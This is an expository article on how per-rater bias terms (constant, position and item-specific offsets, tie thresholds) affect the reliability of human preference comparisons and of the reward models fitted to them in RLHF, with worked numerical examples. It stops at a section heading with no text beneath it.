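# Per-Rater Bias in Preference Comparisons: How an Additive Bias Term Changes the Reliability of Human Feedback

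## Preference comparisons, reward models, and the difference between noise and bias

Per-rater bias is a person's consistent tendency to favour certain kinds of output when judging an AI system, such as longer answers. It matters because developers train language models partly on such judgements, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers then use those choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and they train the language model further to produce responses that score highly. The usual statistical account of the comparisons treats every mistaken choice as independent random noise. The simplest way to include bias in that account is an additive term, a fixed amount for each rater that is added to every judgement that rater makes.

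Researchers used preference comparisons to train other systems before they applied them to chatbots. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error on a reward signal, which the environment normally supplies. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) instead used a human overseer, who compared two short clips of an agent's behaviour and said which was better.

### Collecting the comparisons

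An early and unusually well-documented case for language models is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gathered several summaries of each Reddit post in their sample and sent them in pairs to hired labelers. Labelers first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The released dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues collected more comparisons at a time by having about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses, which yields six to 36 pairs per ranking.

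Some rating interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while others offer eight points and no tie. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal before they train on it. That signal records only which response the rater preferred, and both responses may be wrong, with the preferred one merely less so.

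Written instructions tell raters what to look for but leave some of the weighting to them. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers a list of qualities, roughly in order of importance, that included clarity, accuracy and concision, and warned that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Two conscientious raters can follow these instructions and still consistently weigh concision differently.

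### From a reward gap to a probability

The true reward r(y) of a response y is its value on the scale the developers intend. For two responses y1 and y2 to the same prompt, the reward gap is D = r(y1) - r(y2). A model of comparisons must specify how often a rater picks y1 for a given D.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, uses the logistic function:

P(y1 preferred) = exp(r(y1)) / [exp(r(y1)) + exp(r(y2))] = 1 / (1 + exp(-D))

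With a reward gap of 1, exp(-1) is 0.368, so the probability that a rater prefers the higher-reward response is 1/1.368, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Raters therefore make many mistakes on close pairs and few on pairs with a large gap.

Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, had reached a similar model from psychology. He started from the observation that one person, asked twice about the same two handwriting specimens, does not always give the same answer. Each specimen must therefore produce an impression that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and he defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. If the impressions of the two items have standard deviations σ1 and σ2 and correlation ρ, their difference has the standard deviation

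s_e = √(σ1² + σ2² - 2ρσ1σ2)

and the probability of preferring y1 is Φ(D/s_e), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation has a homely meaning. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, so the two fluctuations rise together and partly cancel. In Thurstone's simplest version the dispersions are equal and the correlation is zero, which makes s_e equal to √2 times the dispersion of a single item.

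With D = 1 and s_e = 1, Thurstone's formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%, compared with 73% under Bradley–Terry. The gap is mostly a difference in units, because the logistic curve corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of π/√3, about 1.81. Using s_e = 1.81 in Thurstone's formula gives Φ(0.55), or 71%. The choice between the two matters little for most purposes, and reward modelling adopted the logistic version.

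Both formulas depend on r(y1) and r(y2) only through their difference, so adding 5 to the reward of every response changes neither D nor any probability. The added constant can differ between prompts, because raters compare only responses to the same prompt. Comparisons therefore determine scores only up to a constant, and a score of 3.2 alone carries no information about quality. Ouyang and colleagues note that the loss they minimise "is invariant to shifts in reward", and they choose the zero point so that demonstrations written by their labelers score 0 on average.

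### Fitting the scores and training on them

A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer has given way to one that produces a single number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe: the model reads the prompt and the response, and the number at the final token (the last of the word-pieces into which it splits the text) serves as the score. Call this fitted score r_θ(y), to keep it apart from the true reward r(y). For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the training loss is

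-log σ(r_θ(y_w) - r_θ(y_l))

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. If the chosen response already leads by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times as strong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the procedure in familiar statistical terms, as logistic regression on reward differences.

If many raters judge the same pair and a share p of them choose y1, the loss is lowest when the fitted gap equals log(p/(1-p)), which inverts the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, a share of 73% gives a fitted gap of about 1. The fit depends only on how often each response wins, not on why raters chose it.

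Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons without regard to who made them. The following sections call this the pooled model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against reading the pooled model's output as a neutral "human preference". The pooled score is a compromise among the evaluators that depends on who judged which pairs and on the loss function.

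The score then becomes the thing to maximise. Stiennon and colleagues let their summarising model write a summary, scored it, and adjusted the model by reinforcement learning to raise

R(x, y) = r_θ(x, y) - β log[π(y|x) / π0(y|x)]

Here x is the post, π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives summary y, and π0(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage of training. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point into text unlike anything the reward model has seen, and β sets the strength of the penalty (0.05 in their main runs). A cruder method skips this training and instead samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest score. An arbitrary constant in r_θ does no harm in either case, because both methods compare responses to the same prompt.

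The method has changed little since. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a reward model built from a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained with the Bradley–Terry objective on human preference pairs, and describes its score as a proxy for response quality. How well the score reflects quality depends on the preference labels used in training.

### Two ways of being wrong about long answers

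Two raters, Ada and Ben, might both misjudge long answers for different reasons. Ada skims them, so she sometimes misses a good paragraph and rates the answer too low, and sometimes misses a blunder and rates it too high. If she saw the same pair again next week, she might well choose differently. Her errors are noise, because they average out to zero over many repetitions. Ben reads every word but mistakes length for thoroughness, so he overrates every long answer. This error is bias, and averaging his repeated judgments doesn't remove it.

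Whether an error is noise or bias depends on its average when the same person judges the same thing repeatedly. Length causes both kinds of error here, so having a known cause does not make an error a bias. Neither does occurring mainly on one type of answer. Ada's errors occur mainly on long answers only because her judgements of them have a larger standard deviation than her judgements of short ones.

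A single wrong label looks the same whether noise or bias produced it. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more material. Such data mostly lacks the repeated judgments that would help distinguish a noisy rater from a biased one, though other patterns in the data may help. Thurstone saw this difficulty. His law applies to one observer who judges each pair many times. To extend it to a group in which everyone judges each pair once, he had to assume that the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Later work often makes the same assumption with little or no comment. For example, Cao and Bayati (2024), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons*, include a bias term for each person in a remark, then set it aside for simplicity.

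### The model with rater terms

To put the terms back, start with how rater u values a single response on a single occasion. The valuation is the true reward r(y), plus a constant c_u that the rater adds to everything, plus an amount b_u(y) particular to that response, plus a random fluctuation. A comparison subtracts one valuation from the other, and c_u drops out because it appears in both. Raters may also lean towards whichever response stands first on the screen, which calls for one more term. The result is that rater u prefers the first-shown response y1 to y2 when

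r(y1) - r(y2) + b_u(y1) - b_u(y2) + k_u + e > 0

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| D = r(y1) - r(y2) | reward gap | difference in true reward between the two responses |
| e | random noise | the part of a judgement that is new each time, with mean zero and standard deviation s_e |
| c_u | constant offset | what rater u adds to every response, such as general leniency |
| b_u(y) | item-specific offset | the persistent amount by which rater u over- or undervalues response y |
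| k_u | position offset | rater u's persistent lean towards the response shown first, or towards the second if negative |
| s_b | offset spread | standard deviation, across raters, of b_u(y1) - b_u(y2) for a pair |
| average of b_u(y) over all raters | shared bias | the part of the item-specific offsets that remains however many similar raters join |

Set every b_u and k_u to zero and the older models return: Thurstone's if e is normal, Bradley–Terry if e is logistic.

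One of Ben's judgements shows how the terms combine. He sees a long answer first and a short one second, and the short one is better by 1, so D = -1. Ben overvalues the long answer by 0.6 and has no offset for the short one. He also slightly favours the first position, with k = 0.1, and the noise in this judgement is +0.7. The sum is -1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.4, which is positive, so he picks the long answer. The sum would be -0.2 without the length offset and -0.3 without the noise, so removing either one would have reversed the label. The dataset records only that the long answer won.

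The offsets are assumed to be persistent, but real raters change with practice. Stiennon and colleagues worried about "labeler drift", a gradual shift in the criteria people apply. To check for it, they included comparisons between one fixed model's summaries and the human-written originals in most batches, and tracked how often each side won. The rate stayed roughly constant, which is mildly reassuring about the workforce as a whole, though individual labelers could have drifted in opposite directions without changing it.

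The term "bias" in this model also doesn't imply that the rater is at fault. An offset is a difference from r, and someone has to choose what r represents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Favoring confident prose is an error if r is factual accuracy. But if r is what the average user would like, a rater who sincerely prefers brevity can have an offset without having made a mistake.

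### Reliable in which sense?

People call preference labels reliable for three different reasons: a rater gives the same label on a second look, raters agree with one another, or the labels match the intended target.

Self-agreement measures a rater's noise. If a rater picks y1 with probability p, two independent judgements of the same pair match with probability p² + (1-p)². For an unbiased rater facing a reward gap of 1 under Bradley–Terry, p is 0.73 and the match rate is only 61%. A rater with no noise always makes the same choice, whatever his offsets are.

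Papers usually report how often raters agree, but agreement does not measure correctness. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues found 72% agreement in their training data. Suppose every labeler has the same chance p of choosing the better response on every pair, independently of the others. An agreement rate of 72.6% then fits both p = 0.84 and p = 0.16, because swapping p and 1-p does not change the formula. Labelers who chose the worse response about five times out of six would therefore produce the same agreement rate. The InstructGPT labelers were very unlikely to be that inaccurate, but the agreement rate alone does not rule it out. Thurstone acknowledged this limit of his own method in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, where he called its proportions "merely proportions of similar judgments".

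Testing a reward model on fresh labels does not reveal a bias that the new labelers share with the old ones. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted that group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labelers whose data they had used. This shows that the scores carry over well to other people hired in the same way, but not that those people prefer the right responses.

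Someone must define the target that labels are checked against. Stiennon and colleagues used their own judgement of what makes a good summary. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a subset of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the researchers' judgement was itself noisy. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on the training comparisons that had enough labels, as one would expect if part of the error was noise. For InstructGPT, the target was the intention of the user who wrote the prompt, which the labelers had to guess from the text because they were not those users.

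Labels can differ widely from the target they are meant to measure. In an earlier project on fine-tuning language models from human feedback, labelers rated the model's summaries highly, but the project's researchers thought they were fairly poor. The labelers liked summaries that copied sentences directly from the source, and the model had learned to copy. Stiennon and colleagues tightened their procedures in response.

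## Which per-rater offsets cancel in a comparison and which remain

The bias term that Cao and Bayati add and then set aside has no effect on the choices in their model. The people in that model compare two candidate prediction models by looking at what each one predicts for the same input x. A candidate has parameters θ, and a person's opinion of it is

U_x(θ) = u_x(θ) + ξ

Here u_x(θ) is the candidate's actual merit on that input, and ξ is random noise with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same spread is logistic, so the model leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. With the bias term, the opinion becomes

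U_x(θ) = u_x(θ) + β_h + ξ

The subscript h stands for the human, and β_h can vary from person to person. It does not depend on θ, however, which makes it the constant offset c_u under another symbol, and it cancels in the same way:

U_x(θ1) - U_x(θ2) = u_x(θ1) - u_x(θ2) + ξ1 - ξ2

A person with β_h = 5 and a person with β_h = -5 have exactly the same chance of choosing θ1, so Cao and Bayati lose nothing by leaving β_h out. Describing biased choices requires a term that differs between the two candidates.

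The same cancellation happens in any model that works with differences. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), a review of the statistical literature, notes that two people can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. For the same reason, a characteristic of the judge such as age can enter these models only by interacting with the items, for example if older judges favour one item over another.

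An error with a single cause can affect the two options differently. Cao and Bayati describe a manager who must say which of two models better predicts what consumers would pay for an electric car. One model predicts $52,000 and the other $41,000. If the right figure is $46,000, the second prediction is closer ($5,000 off, against $6,000). But a manager who misreads the battery range might value the car at $48,000 and find the first prediction closer ($4,000 off, against $7,000). This one mistake raises his opinion of the first model and lowers his opinion of the second. Cao and Bayati acknowledge that such a manager "misreads it the same way when comparing". They give this as a reason to treat choices as probabilistic, although random noise is an awkward way to represent a mistake that he would repeat every time.

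### Position and item-specific offsets

The position offset k_u also depends only on the rater, but it applies only to the response shown first, so it does not cancel. Suppose y1 is better by 0.5 and a rater has k_u = 1 and no noise. With y1 first, the difference in y1's favor is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the rater picks y1. With y2 first, the difference in y2's favor is -0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the rater picks y2. Cattelan's example of such an offset is home advantage in sport, which statisticians handle by adding a term to the difference between the teams' strengths. Many annotation projects shuffle the display order, which spreads the offset over both responses across a large number of pairs, but each individual choice still includes it.

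Item-specific offsets add b_u(y1) - b_u(y2) to a comparison. This difference is zero only when the rater misjudges both responses by the same amount. If Ben overvalues every long answer by 0.6, his bias cancels when he compares two long answers but remains in full when he compares a long one with a short one. The simulations in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) use offsets of this kind. They start from 1,000 items with known scores, pick some at random, and raise or lower the scores of those items by a fixed amount in every comparison.

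Cattelan's main example shows how large such a term can be among real people. In it, 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics compared six foreign universities in pairs and said where they would prefer to spend a semester. The fitted model adds 0.65 to the value of the Paris school for students who know French and 1.00 to the value of the Milan school for students who know Italian. For a student who knows English and does not specialise in management, the estimated chance of preferring London to Paris is 78% without French and 55% with it. (The rest is split between Paris and no preference.) A rater's tendency to overvalue confident prose would enter the equations in the same way, though a French speaker's preference for Paris is not an error.

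Comparing responses side by side may even strengthen an item-specific bias. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested language models as judges and added distracting features, such as assertiveness or extra length, to some responses. On average across the judges, these features flipped about 35% of the pairwise preferences but only about 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. Some of this gap may arise because a very small offset is enough to decide a comparison between two equally good responses but may not change a score on a coarse scale. The judges could have declared a tie in such cases but often did not. It is unclear how far these percentages apply to human raters.

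### Turning ratings into pairs

A constant offset cancels only if the same rater judges both responses. Suppose two responses have true scores of 4 and 3. A strict rater, who takes 1 off every score, gives the better response a 3. A lenient rater, who adds 1 to every score, gives the worse response a 4. A comparison of these two ratings would favor the worse response. Either rater would have ranked the responses correctly by judging both, since the strict rater would score them 3 and 2 and the lenient rater would score them 5 and 4.

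In general, if rater u scores y1 and rater v scores y2, the difference between the scores is

r(y1) - r(y2) + c_u - c_v

plus any item-specific offsets and noise. The order reverses when c_v - c_u is larger than the reward gap. Differences in leniency of this size do seem to occur. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, annotators who rated single items had average scores between 2.30 and 3.65. If they rated comparable items, the most lenient annotator sits 1.35 points above the strictest. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) also ran from 10% to 81%, so annotators differed in how much of the scale they used as well as in where they centred their scores.

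Annotators in the same study agreed more closely when they judged pairs than when they gave ratings. The correlation between one annotator's ranking and the consensus ranking was 0.78 to 0.92 for pairs and 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Leniency alone cannot explain this improvement, because adding a constant to all of one annotator's scores does not change their ranking. Comparisons may have helped by separating items that would have received the same score.

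Forming pairs only within one person's scores removes that person's leniency while keeping the ratings. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, where eight clinicians scored each of the five answer options to questions about psychiatric triage and documentation from 0 to 100. The researchers counted one option as preferred to another whenever the same clinician scored it higher, so a clinician's overall generosity did not matter. For *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, each annotator scored two responses from 1 to 5 and then stated a preference between them. Constant leniency cancels from the difference between those two scores, just as it does from the stated preference.

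Cancellation works less well near the ends of a scale. On a five-point scale, a strict annotator who takes 1 off every score has to give the lowest score to both an option worth 2 and an option worth 1. Lamparth and colleagues worried about a related problem, annotators who have one clear favourite and give all the other options equally low scores. Because Lamparth and colleagues form no comparisons from tied scores, they learn nothing from such an annotator about the order of the weaker options.

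Partly for this reason, they fit a model with two further terms for each annotator a:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(-[γ_a + α_a(β_i - β_j)]))

Here β_i is the value of option i, and α_a is a slope for how sharply the annotator separates good options from bad ones. The offset γ_a is outside the difference, so it does not cancel. Mathematically, it acts as a position offset, favouring whichever option comes first in the formula. It cannot represent leniency, which the pairing has already removed. With γ_a = 1 and two equally good options, the annotator prefers i to j with probability 73%. Swapping the labels also gives 73% for j over i, and both figures can be correct only if the label order represents something real, such as the order on a screen. Lamparth and colleagues intended the two terms to capture habits such as breaking ties and endorsing few answers. They penalise large values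 of γ_a and leave both terms out of the final preference probabilities, which limits any damage.

### "Both are bad", ties, and different prompts

A rater's leniency also affects a comparison when one of the options refers to an absolute standard. On Arena, a platform where people compare answers from two language models, a voter can choose either answer, a tie, or "both bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) treats a "both bad" vote as a sign that neither answer met the voter's own threshold. Of the votes it analysed, 17.0% were "both bad" and 18.7% were ties.

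The offset c_u does not cancel when a rater decides whether both answers are bad, because the rater compares each valuation with a threshold t_u. For answers worth 4 and 3 and a threshold of 3.5, the strict rater from the earlier example sees a 3 and a 2 and rejects both, while the lenient rater picks the better one. The rater affects this decision only through t_u - c_u, so a generous rater and a rater with low standards behave alike. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses this dependence to study a rise in "both are bad" votes. It attributes to the judges the part of the rise that measured changes in prompts, models and interface do not explain.

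Analysts who only want a ranking often discard these votes, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) does. If the noise in each valuation is Gumbel, this does not distort an individual voter's data. Which answer seems better is then statistically independent of how good the better one seems, so the voter's remaining choices keep the same proportions. But the mix of voters still changes, because strict voters drop out more often when both answers are weak. If strict voters also dislike padding more than others do, the remaining votes on weak answers will make padding look more popular than it is. The Arena data do not include voter identities, so this would be hard to check.

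Allowing ties adds another per-rater constant, the threshold τ_u. Rater u declares a tie when the perceived difference lies between -τ_u and τ_u. The leniency c_u still cancels from that difference, but τ_u remains and varies considerably between raters. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tie rates ranged from 0% for one annotator to 25.7% for another, and annotators with more ties tended to agree less with the consensus.

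With a reward gap of 1 and logistic noise, a rater who never declares ties picks the better response 73% of the time. A rater with τ_u = 1 picks the better response 50% of the time, picks the worse one 12% of the time and declares a tie 38% of the time. If the developers drop the ties, the better response wins 81% of the remaining comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of 1.43. If they count each tie as half a win for each response, as the Arena analysis and *Command A* do, the better response wins 69% and the fitted gap is 0.80. The better response comes out ahead either way because the threshold is symmetric, but the size of the fitted gap depends on the rater's threshold and on how the developers handle ties. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) learns such thresholds from the data along with the reward, instead of setting them by hand. Cattelan describes older models that let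 the thresholds differ between judges.

The last case concerns comparisons between answers to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue for such comparisons in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Two answers to one prompt often have similar rewards, while answers to different prompts tend to differ more, which should make the better one easier to spot. They prove that labels become more accurate on average under fairly general conditions. The proof assumes that a rater's accuracy depends only on the size of the reward gap, but a rater may be stricter about medical questions than about recipes. If she takes 1 off every medical answer, the deduction cancels when she compares two medical answers, but it makes a medical answer worth 4 lose to a recipe worth 3.5.

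### Bradley–Terry from bias alone

The same paper shows that the Bradley–Terry model does not need any random noise within a rater. Sun and colleagues assume that each response has a fixed true reward and that annotator A always chooses y1 when

r(y1) + b(y1, A) > r(y2) + b(y2, A)

where b is the annotator's bias for a given response. (It may also depend on the prompt.) The annotator's decision is completely deterministic. They then assume that the difference b(y1, A) - b(y2, A) is an independent draw from the standard logistic distribution for every comparison. The chance that the biases outweigh a given reward gap is then a logistic function of the gap. The result is the Bradley–Terry formula, with all of the randomness coming from the choice of annotator. With normally distributed differences, the same steps lead to Thurstone's model. In either case the distribution is centred on zero,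 which leaves no room for a bias that most annotators share.

The independence assumption is reasonable if every comparison goes to a new annotator. Cattelan likewise considers outcomes independent when a different person makes each comparison, but probably dependent when one person makes several.

With persistent biases, an annotator who sees the same pair twice must give the same answer twice, which independent draws would not guarantee. Persistent biases also constrain choices across different pairs. If one annotator compared three equally good responses in all three possible pairs, with an independent draw for each comparison, every choice would be a coin toss. One time in four, the choices would form a circle: y1 over y2, y2 over y3, and y3 over y1. Persistent biases make a circle impossible because the annotator is in effect ranking three fixed numbers. Sun and colleagues discuss part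 of this problem in a remark, noting that the bias differences for pairs that share a response cannot be independent, and that independent Gumbel biases for each response would still give each difference the right distribution.

That repair does not cover a preference that carries over from one response to another. Suppose the extra value that raters give to a long answer varies between them according to the standard logistic distribution. Each rater judges 100 pairs, with no response repeated, and the short answer is always better by 1. For a single pair and a randomly chosen rater, the chance of a wrong label is 27%, just as Bradley–Terry predicts. If the bias were drawn independently for each pair, nearly every rater would make between 15 and 40 mistakes. If each rater's length preference persists, 73% of raters make no mistakes and 27% get all 100 wrong. The average error rate is the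 same, but the 100 labels from one rater contain only one draw of the bias. A workforce of about 40 people, like the one behind InstructGPT, supplies about 40 draws however many comparisons it produces.

### Ratings and comparisons with the same bias

Comparisons seem safer than ratings for collecting feedback, since a rater's leniency cancels in comparisons but can spoil pooled ratings. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines how far theory supports this. In a contextual bandit problem, a system sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward. Choosing a response to a prompt is one example. Ji and colleagues measure success by how much less reward the learned behaviour earns than the best possible choices would.

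Ji and colleagues start from a common model that treats a rating as the true reward plus a bias Δ plus noise. The bias depends on the action and the situation, so it would remain in a comparison too. If it is large enough to make a worse action look better on average, the best action cannot be identified from any number of ratings. They consider this unrealistic, arguing that a person's bias should not prevent them from recognising the best action in expectation. They replace the additive bias with a function h̄ that distorts rewards without changing their order. In their example, h̄(r) = r², which turns rewards of 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.04 and 0.01 and shrinks the gap from 0.1 to 0.03. Requiring the order to be preserved is convenient for the proofs, but it excludes a rater like Ben, who likes length enough to prefer worse answers.

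Under this model, biased ratings can slow learning. With the squared distortion and ratings spread evenly over all situations and actions, the loss on some problems shrinks no faster than n^(-1/4), where n is the number of ratings, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. For comparisons that follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, Ji and colleagues give a bound that shrinks at about n^(-1/2), so halving it takes about four times as much data. Learning from ratings can be even less reliable when the data thoroughly cover only the best actions. If the noise has heavy tails and the learner knows only its variance, some of the loss can remain however large the dataset grows.

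So far only the ratings contain bias. To make the contest fair, Ji and colleagues put the distorted rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula as well. For one situation with two actions, and distorted rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the numbers of samples needed to find the better action satisfy

n_rate / n_pref < 0.25σ²

where σ² describes the variance of the rating noise. Ratings therefore need fewer samples whenever σ² is 4 or less, which allows a standard deviation of 2 on a scale only 1 wide. The Bradley–Terry model itself implies noise with a variance of about 1.64 in each of the two valuations. If ratings are just as noisy, the bound is 0.41, and comparisons need more than twice as many samples. This makes sense, because a rating conveys how good a response seemed and a comparison conveys only which one seemed better.

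Ji and colleagues conclude that the theoretical advantage of comparisons comes largely from assuming that they contain less bias and noise. They take the practical success of comparisons as evidence that this assumption is roughly true. This inference is plausible but indirect, and the results with language-model judges suggest that the assumption may fail for features such as length and assertiveness.

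Ji and colleagues' analysis also leaves out the case where comparisons help most, when a strict rater scores one response and a lenient rater scores the other. It describes all the ratings with a single function h̄, and the condition h̄(0) = 0 rules out a constant shift, which they call trivial. A constant shift is trivial if it applies to every rating, but shifts that differ between raters can reverse the order of the two responses. Comparisons then have an advantage, unless developers calibrate each rater's scores first or have the same person score both responses.

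## How persistent offsets change the accuracy of labels and of the learned reward

An offset that does not cancel makes labels less accurate, and how much damage it does depends on who supplies the next label. Take a pair in which y1 is better by D = 1, with noise of standard deviation s_e = 1 and no position offset. Write B_u for b_u(y1) - b_u(y2), the net effect of rater u's item-specific offsets on this pair. Across raters, B_u follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s_b = 1. Rater u prefers y1, the better response, when

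1 + B_u + e > 0

A rater's personal gap is D + B_u, the part that stays the same on every occasion. When D = 1, a rater with B_u = -1.2 has a personal gap of -0.2 and will pick the worse response slightly more often than not, however many times they repeat the comparison.

### Asking the same rater again or asking someone else

When a randomly chosen rater gives one label, the offset and the noise are both random quantities, so their variances add. The label is right with probability

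Φ(D / √(s_e² + s_b²)) = Φ(1/√2) = 76%

Raters with the same noise and no offsets would be right 84% of the time. Once developers collect more labels for the pair, it matters whether offsets or extra noise caused the lost accuracy.

If one rater labels the same pair many times, the noise averages out and the majority answer matches the sign of that rater's personal gap. That answer is correct if B_u is above -1, which holds for Φ(1) ≈ 84% of raters. For the other 16%, collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

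Each new rater brings a new offset, so if each rater gives one label, the labels are independent and each is right with probability 76%. The probability that the majority is right therefore approaches 1 as the number of raters grows. With three raters it is 86%, which is higher than one rater can reach with any number of labels. With nine raters it is 96%. Without offsets, five labels would be enough to pass 95%.

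All of this assumes that the offsets average zero. If raters instead overvalue y2 by 1.5 on average, perhaps because it is longer, the average personal gap is 1 - 1.5 = -0.5. A single label is then right only 36% of the time, and adding raters makes the majority vote less likely to be right.

| Labels collected for the pair | Majority right, no shared bias | Majority right, shared bias of -1.5 |
|---|---|---|
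| One label | 76% | 36% |
| Three labels from one rater | 80% | 34% |
| One label from each of three raters | 86% | 30% |
| Endless labels from one rater | 84% | 31% |
| One label from each of very many raters | tends to 100% | tends to 0% |

### What 1,000 judgements from ten raters are worth

Some interfaces ask how strongly a rater prefers one response, which gives a number instead of a choice. If the number is the personal gap plus fresh noise, the arithmetic becomes simple. Let R raters each give m scores for the same pair. One rater's average equals D + B_u plus the average of m noise terms, so its variance around D is s_b² + s_e²/m. Averaging over R independent raters divides this by R:

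variance = s_b²/R + s_e²/(Rm)

More labels shrink the noise term, but only more raters shrink the offset term. Suppose offsets and noise each have a variance of 1. With ten raters giving 100 scores each, the variance of the average score is 1/10 + 1/1,000 = 0.101, nearly all of it from offsets. With 1,000 raters giving one score each, it would be 1/1,000 + 1/1,000 = 0.002.

The effective sample size expresses this as the number of raters who, with one score each, would give an equally precise average. Setting (s_b² + s_e²)/n equal to the variance above and solving for n gives

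n = Rm / [1 + (m - 1)q], where q = s_b² / (s_b² + s_e²)

The share of a single judgement's variance that comes from the persistent offset is q, which is 0.5 in the example. The 1,000 scores from ten raters are therefore only as informative as 1,000/50.5, or about 20, independent scores. One score from each rater would already provide 10 independent scores, so the other 990 add the equivalent of only about ten more. With R raters, the equivalent number of independent scores cannot exceed R/q, however many scores each rater gives.

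Small offsets still matter when each rater does a lot of work. With s_b = 0.2, offsets account for less than 4% of the variance of one judgement, yet the 1,000 scores are worth only about 208. (Measurements of how much real raters differ come later.)

The loss of precision has little effect on a pair with D = 1, because the average of the 1,000 scores has a standard deviation of only 0.32. But if D is 0.2, the average puts the wrong response ahead 26% of the time, which would almost never happen with 1,000 different raters.

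### Offsets that recur across different pairs

Reward-model data rarely contain 100 judgements of one pair. Sun and colleagues point out that each response usually appears in a single comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. The reward model has to learn about one response from labels on other responses that share its features. Whether an offset averages out therefore depends on whether it recurs with those features.

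Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the prompt and response. Rater bias fits naturally into this form if each rater has slightly different weights. For length alone,

B_u = w_u × (length of y1 - length of y2)

where w_u is the extra weight that rater u gives to length. Ben, for example, has a positive w_u.

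The offset spread s_b then depends on the pair as well as on the workforce. Suppose D = 1 and w_u has a standard deviation of 1 per 100 words. When two responses are equally long, s_b is zero and a single label is right 84% of the time. Accuracy falls to the 76% of the running example when the lengths differ by 100 words, and to 67% when they differ by 200. The same raters therefore look more or less reliable depending on which pairs they receive.

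The variance formula carries over from the reward gap to the weight that the pooled model gives to length. If s_w is the standard deviation of w_u and v is the average squared difference in length, the weight estimated from scores has variance

s_w²/R + s_e²/(Rmv)

provided that length differences are unrelated to the other features. Ten raters provide only ten draws of w_u, even if every one of their 1,000 scores concerns a new pair. An offset that belongs to a single response behaves differently. Perhaps a rater dislikes one answer because it mentions a town he hates. He is unlikely to meet the town again, so across many pairs such offsets are separate draws and average out much as noise does.

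### How many labels to ask of each rater

If a new rater cost nothing to recruit, one label per rater would be the best use of a fixed number of labels for estimating an average score. Real projects pay to find, screen and train people. Let c_r be the cost of adding a rater and c_l the cost of one label. A total budget C then satisfies C = R(c_r + m c_l). Substituting for R in the variance formula gives

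variance = (s_b² + s_e²/m)(c_r + m c_l) / C

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on m. The term m s_b² c_l grows with m because money spent on more labels from one person is not available for recruiting others. The term s_e² c_r/m shrinks with m because more labels spread the cost of recruitment. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

m = (s_e/s_b) √(c_r/c_l)

If recruiting a rater costs as much as 100 labels and the two standard deviations are equal, each rater should give ten labels. A budget worth 2,200 labels then pays for 20 raters and gives a variance of 0.055. Asking each rater for 100 labels leaves money for only 11 raters and gives a variance of 0.092. Collecting one label per rater gives about the same variance as collecting 100, because recruitment uses almost the whole budget.

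Because of the square root, the best number of labels per rater, m, rises slowly with the cost of recruiting. Even if recruiting a rater costs 10,000 times as much as a label, the best m is 100. The best m is much larger when raters hardly differ. With s_b = 0.1, it reaches 100 when recruiting costs only 100 times as much as a label. It is therefore worth estimating s_b in a pilot before hiring. The same calculation applies to a weight on length, with s_w√v in place of s_b. The calculation leaves out shared bias, which adds the same error at every m.

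### Do mean-zero offsets average out?

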